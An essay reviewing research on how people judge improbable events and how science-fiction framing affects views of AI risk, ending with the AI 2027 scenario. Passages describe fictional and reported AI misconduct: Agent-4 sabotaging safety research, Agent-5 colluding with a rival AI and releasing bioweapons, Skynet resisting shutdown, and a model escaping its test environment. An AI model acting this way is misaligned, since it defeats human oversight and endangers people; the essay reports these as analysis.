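Yudkowsky cited no experiments to show that people judge claims improbable because they sound absurd. The closest experiments come from psychologists who study children. They wanted to know how people learn to tell strange but possible events from impossible ones, and found that young children often don't make the distinction.

In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children, aged four to eight, and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple. Others were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The rest were improbable but possible, such as drinking onion juice or keeping a lion as a pet.

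Children of all ages agreed with the adults about the ordinary and the impossible events, but not about the improbable ones. Four-year-olds judged the improbable events impossible nearly as often as they did the impossible ones, according to the summary in Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. Six-year-olds judged the improbable events impossible about half the time, and even eight-year-olds accepted them as possible less often than adults did. Shtulman and Carey asked the question in different ways in three further experiments, and preschoolers still tended to judge improbable events impossible.

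### How well the finding has held up

Many research groups have since replicated the result, according to a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), *Denying the possible*. The result holds whether the experimenter shows the child photographs, drawings or nothing, and researchers have found it in China and Iran as well as in Western countries. The review concludes that the popular view of children as willing to believe anything is badly wrong.

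Children also reject machines they have never come across, including, in one study, voice changers and motion detectors, both of which exist. This is the closest result in this literature to the argument about AI, but it shows only that children's scepticism extends to unfamiliar technology.

In one clear exception, children who see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally understand that someone who reaches in without looking could pull out the red marble. The chance is about 9 per cent, close to Hubinger's minimum figure for human extinction. So the events children deny must be strange in some way beyond being unlikely, such as an alligator under the bed. The review points out that the marbles may also be easier because the child can see every possible outcome and doesn't have to think of any.

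Pabla and colleagues tested whether children deny that improbable events could happen because they misunderstand the question. "You can't do that" may mean that something is impossible or that it is forbidden, so a child who says that nobody could have a pet peacock may mean that nobody should. The researchers asked half of 159 children aged four to seven whether someone *could* have a pet peacock, and the other half whether anyone ever *had*, which is a question about facts rather than rules. Children said yes to the improbable events roughly a third of the time when asked what could happen, and only about a fifth of the time when asked what had happened.

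In a second experiment, they told 61 children about claims such as somebody having a pet peacock, and asked whether each could be true. The children accepted fewer than a quarter of the improbable claims. Unlike most earlier studies, neither experiment found that older children accepted more improbable events, perhaps because each child heard about only four of them.

### Three explanations

Shtulman and Carey proposed that a child who judges an improbable event impossible has tried to imagine circumstances in which it would happen, failed, and concluded that there are none. A child who cannot think where onion juice would come from decides that nobody could drink it. Adults seem to ask instead whether anything would prevent the event. When researchers ask why nobody can walk through a wall, a four-year-old may say "you would hit your head", while a ten-year-old is more likely to say that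 walls and people are both hard.

A person who says "I can't see how a computer could take over the world" may be reasoning like the four-year-old. Failing to imagine a way is some evidence that there isn't one, but only to the extent that we would expect to have thought of it if it existed. A chess beginner who can't see how a grandmaster could beat him has learned very little about his chances of winning.

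But the inability to imagine circumstances can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, six- and seven-year-olds had to explain how someone got an unusual pet, and some said that it came from a pet shop. Even after explaining how it could happen, most of them still said it was impossible.

On a rival account, children judge whether an event is possible by searching their memories for something similar that has really happened. Goulding and Friedman tested this with 120 children aged four to six in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events* (2020). Before asking whether a person could have a pet zebra, they told some children about a person with a pet elephant and others about a person with a pet dog, with a photograph as proof. Neither fact explains how someone could get a zebra.

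The five- and six-year-olds who had heard about the elephant mostly said that a pet zebra was possible, and those who had heard about the dog mostly said it wasn't. They responded in the same way to the other five pairs of events. The four-year-olds mostly said yes whichever fact they had heard, which Goulding and Friedman could not explain. The study also had no group that heard no fact, so in principle hearing about the dog could have lowered acceptance, rather than hearing about the elephant raising it. Goulding and Friedman think this unlikely, since children in other studies deny such events without prompting.

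Later work found that an explanation helps most when it comes with a precedent. Telling children that a juicer squeezes the liquid out of things like apples did not make them more willing to believe in cauliflower juice. They became more willing when the same explanation used pickles as the example, and this worked better than giving the pickle precedent without the explanation. Michel de Montaigne suggested something similar in the sixteenth century, when he wrote that it is "rather familiarity than knowledge" that makes things stop seeming strange.

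This would explain why people who warn about AI so often cite humans displacing other animals as a precedent, and why sceptics so often cite electricity. A suitable precedent makes listeners more willing to accept a claim, but it could do so even if the claim is false. Goulding and Friedman did not test whether a well-chosen fact would also lead children to accept something truly impossible, and they recommend that someone test this.

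The remaining explanation is that young children do not yet distinguish what is possible from what is normal. In *Differentiating "could" from "should"* (Shtulman and Phillips, 2018), 80 children and 101 adults heard about Melissa, who doesn't want to go to school. Her possible solutions were to snap her fingers and make it Saturday, bring her mother to all her classes, wear her pyjamas to school, or lie that the school is closed. Participants judged whether each solution could happen or whether it would be okay.

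| Type of event | Children under 6 who said it could happen | Children over 6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (making it Saturday) | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable (bringing her mother) | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional (wearing pyjamas) | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral (lying) | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The younger children gave almost the same answer about the mother, the pyjamas and the lie. They also tended to think that impossible acts, such as floating in the air, were wrong. Shtulman and Phillips conclude that young children can tell abnormal events from ordinary ones but are much worse at telling kinds of abnormal event apart.

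Only this one of the three accounts explains why children say that nobody could lie or cheat, though they have surely seen it happen and probably done it themselves. But if rule-breaking were the main reason for their denials, they should deny immoral acts more firmly than odd ones, and most studies find the opposite. Goulding and colleagues suggest that each account may explain part of the pattern. A sense of what is normal could make "impossible" the default answer to anything unexpected, and precedents and explanations could then lead the child to change it.

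### What adults do

Adults mostly accept that improbable events are possible. They know that somebody could drink onion juice, even if they have never heard of anyone doing so. These experiments are therefore not the strong evidence for an absurdity heuristic that they would be if adults shared the children's default.

The adults in Shtulman and Phillips's study, who were university students, denied that about one in six improbable events were possible, but only about one in 30 unconventional ones. Like children, adults also take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions*, Goulding, Khan and colleagues (2024) conclude that judgments about possibility often come from intuition with little reflection, and that they change with age because what people know and how they retrieve it change.

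Adults may still have the child's first reaction but have learned to correct it. Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman (2024) seem to hold this view. They describe a "knee-jerk reaction" that owning a crocodile is impossible, and say that adults can overcome it by thinking of a mechanism or a precedent. If they are right, adults who have no time to think should answer more like children.

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked adults to judge what was possible, giving some of them only 1.5 seconds to answer and letting others take their time. In an example they gave on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and the reader has to say whether he could hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, or teleport. According to Inside Science, hurried participants often said it was impossible for him to do something morally questionable, such as sneak onto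 public transport. Time pressure did not make participants more likely to call improbable events impossible.

This counts against the idea that adults reject whatever is strange until they have thought about it. The idea could still be right if 1.5 seconds is long enough to correct a mistake about a car and people need far longer to think about an AI takeover, but the experiment doesn't support that explanation.

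The best evidence for something like an absurdity heuristic in adults comes from *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events* (2021), in which Goulding and Friedman gave American adults a list of 80 events, ranging from eating an apple to living for a thousand years. One group of 56 people rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen. A separate group of 64 rated whether they had heard of it, or something similar, happening. Across the 80 events, the average ratings from the two groups had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

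Most of that is unsurprising, because everyone has heard of people eating apples and nobody has heard of anyone living for a thousand years. The correlation of 0.61 among the 18 events that people found neither clearly impossible nor clearly like something they knew is more useful. It means that similarity statistically accounts for a little over a third of the variation in how possible those events seemed.

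Goulding and Friedman call the result preliminary. It compares average ratings of events, so it doesn't show how any one person reasons. They also worry that a rating from 1 to 5 may measure how likely people think an event is, since an event is either possible or not. That would be a flaw in a study of possibility, but it would make the result more relevant to the absurdity heuristic, which is about judging things improbable. Even so, a correlation can't show that the lack of a precedent caused the low ratings. People may have had other reasons to doubt the events that lacked a precedent.

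Adults' views of what future technology can do also seem to depend on more than engineering. In a 2013 study of university-educated adults by Shtulman and Lester Tong, some thought it might one day be possible to teleport an object to a distant place, and others thought it never would be. Those who accepted more such extraordinary achievements also tended to approve of more unusual behaviour, such as cleaning a toilet with an American flag. The two questions are otherwise unrelated, which suggests that some people are more tolerant of strange things than others.

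In a study of 240 children aged five to eight and 550 adults, Khan and Starmans let some participants answer "possible, but unlikely" instead of just "possible". All age groups chose "impossible" less often when they had this option. A critic who calls AI catastrophe science fiction may likewise mean only that it is unlikely, and might say so if asked for a probability.

The same study found that children think more things are possible in the future than in the past. Khan and Starmans report this for every type of event. Goulding and colleagues, however, write in their review that the difference was clearest in older children's judgments of impossible events, such as having a pet unicorn, and did not appear for improbable ones. On either account, placing an event in the future, as any forecast about AI does, doesn't make it seem less possible to children.

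So the experiments support an absurdity heuristic in adults only indirectly. They show that people begin life with a strong tendency to confuse the strange with the impossible, and that adults' judgments still vary with whether they know of something similar. They don't show that adults give strange events too low a probability. An adult who agrees that an AI takeover is possible could still put its chance at one in a million, and an experiment in which people judge only whether events are possible would not reveal that estimate.

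### When the unfamiliar seems more dangerous

Two older findings appear to suggest the opposite. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described research in which members of the public tended to rate hazards as riskier when they were new, hard to observe or poorly understood. In one comparison, members of the American League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. If unfamiliarity makes a danger seem greater, we would expect people to overestimate the risk from AI.

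Unfamiliarity influenced the ratings, but dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, was more closely related to them. Nuclear power scores high on both, and an AI catastrophe would too.

The two lines of research can both be right, because their participants answered different questions. The children were asked whether something could happen at all. Slovic's participants rated the risk of things everybody knew existed, such as nuclear power and pesticides, and a risk rating reflects how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. An unfamiliar danger might therefore be harder to believe in but more frightening to those who do believe in it.

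Suppose 90 per cent of people take a familiar hazard seriously and rate its risk at 4 out of 10, while the rest rate it at 0. The average rating is 3.6. Now suppose only 30 per cent take an unfamiliar hazard seriously, but they rate it at 8. The rating among people who take the hazard seriously has doubled, but the overall average has fallen to 2.4. A researcher who asked only about hazards that everyone accepts would see only the increase. These numbers are invented, and neither set of studies tested whether unfamiliarity has both effects. If it does, opinion about AI catastrophe should be split between people who dismiss it and people who are very worried, with fewer in between than for a familiar danger such as house fires.

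The other finding is that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a university football team became more optimistic about the team. Carroll attributed these results to the availability heuristic, since an outcome that people have just pictured comes to mind more easily. On this evidence, decades of films about murderous computers should have made an AI catastrophe seem more likely.

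Carroll's participants, however, already knew that either candidate could win. Picturing an event may raise its probability for someone who accepts that it can happen, and raise it much less for someone who doesn't. Research on children fits this suggestion. Six- to eight-year-olds who were asked to picture improbable events, such as a person turning applesauce blue, found this easier than picturing impossible ones, but they often still denied that the improbable events could happen. Adults may respond differently.

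A film also lets people picture an event without showing them that anything like it has really happened. The children who accepted the zebra had seen a photograph of a real person with a real elephant. When an unusual event comes from a story, children may learn only that it happens in stories. Brandon Goulding reports in his dissertation, *Beyond causality*, that children accepted impossible events in stories and dreams only if the events were especially typical of stories or dreams. Someone who has watched *The Terminator* several times may similarly find a robot uprising very easy to picture and therefore think of it as something that happens in films.

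## What the words "robot" and "killer robots" do to readers and voters

If people think of a robot uprising as something that happens in films, a single word that marks a text as science fiction might change how they treat it. The literary scholar Chris Gavaler and the psychologist Dan Johnson ran two studies of how such cues affect readers and got different results.

In the first, *The genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2017), about 150 people read a story set either in the present day or in a science-fiction world. Some versions included explanatory statements, and others left readers to infer more. Readers of the science-fiction version thought it was worse literature. They put less effort into understanding what the characters were thinking and more into understanding the story's world, and they scored lower on comprehension regardless of how hard they had tried.

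Someone who read an AI forecast this way might puzzle over the machines and miss the argument. Gavaler and Johnson blamed the expectations that the science-fiction setting triggered, but that version may simply have been harder to read, because an unfamiliar world gives readers more to figure out. The whole setting changed between the two versions, so the study can't separate these explanations.

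Their follow-up came closer to doing so. In *The literary genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2020), 204 people each read one of two stories that were identical except that one had the word "daughter" where the other had "robot". This time the two groups understood the story equally well, thought equally highly of it and made the same effort to follow the plot and the characters. The only difference was that readers of the robot version worked harder to imagine the world of the story. Those who worked hardest at this were also the most engaged, intellectually and emotionally.

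The only result found in both studies is that readers put extra effort into understanding the story's world. A full science-fiction setting may still make a story harder to follow, but the word "robot" didn't make people read carelessly. With only about 100 readers of each version, though, the second study could have missed a small loss of comprehension. Neither study measured whether readers believed in a risk, and people can understand a story without believing it.

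Other labels do affect what people remember. Zwaan (1994), in *Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension*, told some people they were reading literary stories and others they were reading news. Those who expected literature read more slowly and remembered the wording better, but remembered less about the situation described. A forecast presented as a story might leave readers remembering its phrases but with a vaguer idea of what it predicts, although Zwaan tested literature in general rather than science fiction.

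### Learning from stories

Psychologists have found that reading a story often changes people's beliefs about the real world, even when they know it's fiction.

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, had students read stories that contained weak, unsupported assertions and were set either at their own school or at a different one. The researchers expected students to examine the assertions properly only if they knew the setting. Consistent with this, students' beliefs changed only when the story was set at the other school.

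Only half of this result has held up. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications, in which students again became more willing to accept what the characters said in conversation, but the story's location made no reliable difference. The result therefore doesn't support the argument that science fiction is especially persuasive because nobody knows the future well enough to check it, since that argument depends on the location having an effect.

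Warnings don't help much either. In 2006 the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students stories that contained factual errors and later tested their general knowledge. The students repeated errors from the stories, and warning them beforehand that the stories contained mistakes did not reduce this. They repeated fewer errors, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one.

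Part of the explanation may be that people who are enjoying a story don't stop to argue with it. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) developed a scale for "transportation", or how absorbed someone is in a story, and found that more absorbed people held beliefs closer to the story's. People may just get absorbed in stories they already agree with, but in the last of four experiments, with 258 participants, they used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs also moved away from the story's. Calling a story fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards.

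The word "fiction" may make people less critical. Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, had 392 students read a speech, telling some that it was a real event and others that it was written as drama. Students who thought it was real appeared to examine it more critically, but it persuaded both groups equally.

These findings mostly concern claims that a story makes in passing about the ordinary world, which people can accept without accepting the story's premise. The findings therefore conflict less with the science-fiction dismissal than they seem to. Without believing in time travel, a viewer of *The Terminator* might well come away thinking that a computer becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes self-aware. That belief could mislead some viewers into worrying that computers are about to become self-aware, and others into concluding that there is nothing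 to worry about because they see no sign of it. None of these experiments used films about AI, so this is a guess about what viewers learn from such films.

### The campaign against killer robots

The best-known political test of science-fiction language concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. A coalition of activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in spring 2013, and critics accused it of using scare tactics. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about these weapons, wondered whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), published by an Estonian defence institute, quotes his remark and says science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise.

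The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation against the campaign soon after the campaign launched, and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference.

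One reader of the post had the opposite worry, that a comic-book phrase would make a serious issue look silly. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But her comparison measured only the overall effect, which could stay the same if the phrase alarmed one person in twenty and made another one in twenty laugh. She could also have missed a small effect in either direction, because chance alone can produce a difference of about six percentage points between two groups of 500.

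Kevin Young and Carpenter published a larger study in 2018, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly affected opinion overall.

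The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if they were asked about films first. The link between watching these films and opposing the weapons is a correlation, and people who watch many of them may differ from others in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films matter, because Young and Carpenter varied the order themselves. But it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more likely.

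Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans oppose these weapons because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their answers, and many raised moral or tactical objections. openDemocracy's earlier *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* found that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, groups one would not expect a film to frighten most easily.

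However, the reasons people give may not be the real causes of their opinions. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an American survey from 2016 in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If nearly everybody already thinks of these films when the subject comes up, mentioning them again in an experiment will have no effect, even if 30 years of watching them has shaped opinion a great deal. Young and Carpenter's result is therefore good evidence about what campaigners can achieve with a phrase, but much weaker evidence about how films have shaped opinion.

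A short text can change opinion about these weapons if it gives a reason. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, pointed out in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that public support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter agreed, though the two disagreed about some survey methods.

### Science-fiction viewers who like AI

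A University of Delaware survey of about 1,900 Americans in March 2020 seems to contradict the finding about heavy viewers. According to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, 67 per cent of people who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who never did. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because the films so often make AI the villain.

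The two surveys covered different questions. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still oppose a machine that decides whom to kill. Science fiction may also attract people who already like technology. Men and younger people tend to have more favourable views of AI, and if they also watch more science fiction, that would account for part of the gap.

A better way to find out whether viewing changes opinion is to follow the same people over time, as Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did with a national panel in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. People who followed technology news changed their support for AI in a predictable way, but watching science fiction was related to a change only under certain conditions. These results don't support the simple view that the films make people afraid of AI, or that they make people like it.

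The Delaware survey also included an experiment that is more useful for judging the science-fiction dismissal, because it showed some participants Skynet alongside a warning about extinction. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave all 1,936 participants a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. Each participant also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly household robots or film villains, or saw no picture. The villains were a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films.

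The participants then rated their support for AI, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4. People who read only the warning averaged 2.41 and people who read only the hopeful statement averaged 2.59, a small but statistically significant difference. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did when the researchers took the text into account. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful statement and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning.

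People who saw the warning with a picture of the Terminator supported AI less than any other group. If the picture had made the warning look ridiculous, they should have been less worried than people who saw the warning without it. The picture's effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they are the highest and lowest of 16 averages, each from about 120 people. With groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. The study also measured support for AI, not how likely people thought a catastrophe was, so someone could have found the picture unpleasant without finding the warning any more believable.

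### Warnings of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, to find out which would get the public to demand regulation. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

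Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films are partly to blame, because killer robots and charismatic heroes leave audiences feeling that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" and not in a serious policy debate. They are describing the science-fiction dismissal, which they want to overcome. Their experiment didn't test this explanation, because it didn't compare a warning that sounded like a film with one that didn't. They also give three other reasons why the extinction messages might fail, any of which could produce the same result without science fiction: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives.

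The method also shows only which messages people prefer over others. A message that comes last in every comparison might still persuade people who read it alone.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) presents evidence against Zador and LeCun's claim that worrying about a takeover distracts people from likelier harms. It reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Emma Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called that label "totally inappropriate" but accepted the finding.

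For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. None studied science or engineering. Fifty mentioned science fiction without being asked, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. The usual view was that it exaggerates a real problem.

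Many of the students placed the worst futures far off, typically 100 to 200 years away. In practice this is nearly the same as dismissing the danger, since Hubinger's warning was about the next ten years. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. Their interviews give this some support, but the interviewers asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged the students to think of distant dates. A few students reacted against the gloom of the films and became more optimistic about AI. Others thought AI's recent progress had made the films more realistic.

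### Whether to accept the comparison

People who warn about AI have argued for years over what to say when somebody asks whether they mean *The Terminator*. Matthew Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper this on a podcast in March 2021, and she answered, "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator." Piper thought that stories about robots that come to hate humanity and hunt people with guns had damaged work on the problem, because anyone who thinks of those stories will find the whole subject ridiculous.

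A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thought she should have said yes, apart from the time travel. In skluug's view, the films and the researchers share the ideas that we may build machines more powerful than ourselves and that those machines may not share our goals. In the first film, Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, not because it hates them, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Russell's coffee robot disables the person near the switch for much the same reason.

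skluug also argued that denying the likeness can backfire. If an advocate says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. This is a good point, but skluug went too far in calling the usual reason for the denial "fundamentally dishonest". An advocate may sincerely think that the differences matter more. As skluug admits, the film shows a fairly even fight, which people would probably not get against a machine far cleverer than they are, and some researchers expect a catastrophe of a different kind, in which people come to rely on AI systems that then fail.

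Yglesias took skluug's side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He conceded that most people remember the films for Arnold Schwarzenegger's fights, while the relevant part, when Skynet starts a nuclear war, happens off screen. But far more people will watch a good film than read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Yglesias admitted skimming. He added that the films annoy researchers who aren't worried about AI, and took this as a sign that worried researchers should use them. That argument is weak, because a film can also annoy experts by being wrong.

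Piper and skluug predicted different reactions from listeners, but none of the experiments compared an advocate who accepts the likeness with one who denies it. The indirect evidence slightly favors skluug. The phrase "killer robots" didn't make Americans take autonomous weapons less seriously on average, and a picture of a Terminator didn't weaken a warning about the end of humanity. Piper's worry may still be right about particular audiences, such as engineers or officials, who have to decide quickly which ideas deserve their time. The surveys covered the general public, so they don't show how those audiences react.

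The closest thing to a direct test comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious ran two rounds with groups of conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

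For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. In response, participants named films such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and they found the script much more persuasive than the first one. Engagious credits the incident, which most participants had never heard of. The groups were small and the script changed in several ways at once, so we can't tell whether the admission about science fiction helped, though it clearly didn't stop people from taking the danger seriously.

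The experiments with children also suggest that a real incident matters, since the children accepted the idea of a pet zebra after hearing about a real pet elephant. In two cases where fiction seems to have helped a cause, people already knew of a real incident too. Trippenbach and colleagues say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was influential because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, recalls that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for work on asteroids, but people had already seen a comet hit Jupiter. These cases are too few to prove a rule, and Ord doubts that other causes could repeat the success.

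When a speaker accepts the comparison, listeners may pick up the film's mistakes along with its premise, a risk that neither side discussed. Marsh and Fazio's results suggest that a general reminder that it's only a film will do little to prevent this, and that people do better when they notice each mistake as it comes up. If a stranger asks about *The Terminator*, Yglesias recommends answering "Basically!" and immediately adding that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns.

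## AI 2027 and whether advocates think in plots

People who warn about AI also write stories about it. In April 2025 five of them published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast with two endings, one in which an AI kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Scott Alexander, the blogger who made fun of Neom, rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts.

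### The plot

OpenBrain, an invented American company, builds a series of AI systems, each better at AI research than the last. In early 2026, Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Agent-3, which arrives in March, programs better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which each think about 50 times as fast as a person and together make a year's progress on algorithms every week.

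In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company can check whether Agent-4 is honest only in narrow areas, so elsewhere the training rewards looking honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 develops its own goals, quietly sabotages some safety research and plans to build a successor that will be loyal to it. Researchers find signs of this but no proof. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and with a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

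In the darker ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which gives officials such good advice that they hand it more and more authority. Agent-5 then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint successor replaces them both and releases biological weapons in mid-2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. Earlier in the scenario, in May 2027, officials underestimate the pace of progress partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction to them.

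Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 as a story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They write that filling in the details made them notice questions they had missed and lets other people check later who was right. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". The group wrote one period at a time, asking what would come next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

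AI 2027 says that it was written without any particular ending in mind. Working forwards gives some protection against building a plot backwards from its ending, but writers who already expect disaster may still find that each next step leads towards it.

The title is easy to misread. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but they thought it more likely than not that it would arrive later. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, every other year less, and all the years after 2027 a combined 65 per cent. That would make 2027 the most likely single year, even though human-level AI would probably arrive later.

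### "A work of fiction"

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and compared it to a Michael Crichton thriller. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended reading it twice, once as a forecast and once as speculative fiction that grew out of AI lab culture. A critique reposted on the forum LessWrong, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, objected that the arms race with China serves as the "primary driving plot and conflict", so every coincidence in the story makes OpenAI and America look good.

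Marcus also complained that AI 2027 introduces new agents without explaining how engineers would build them, and that terms such as "neuralese recurrence" work like the made-up technology in *Star Trek*. That comparison is unfair to neuralese, which has a definition. Today's models reason at length by writing words down and reading them back, and each word or piece of a word carries about 17 bits of information. A model using neuralese would instead pass itself long lists of numbers, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information but which people couldn't read. Researchers at Meta had already published a version in 2024. AI 2027 predicts that neuralese will become worthwhile by April 2027 because techniques will have improved and because post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, will make up a larger share of training. Marcus could fairly reply that it doesn't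 specify what the better techniques would be.

His best technical objection is about training data. Companies can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check answers this way for a question such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. The story simply assumes that the models become good enough at judging such work to train on it.

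### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that by the end of 2025 the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. In both, Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own scenario. Todd (2026), an outsider, ranked it among the most accurate AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but relied on their figure for its overall pace. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) judged the technical forecasts roughly on track and the China forecast wrong.

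| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
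| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top American companies |
| China's AI laboratories from mid-2026 | merging under state direction | still competing with one another |

The rest of the plot depends most on the prediction that AI will speed up AI research. Marcus thought it a long shot that AI would be "great" at this by the end of 2025, and he was largely right about the date. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, conceded in early 2026 that AI was helping a lot with programming but much less with other parts of research.

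Then, in the autumn of 2026, the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of their scenario.

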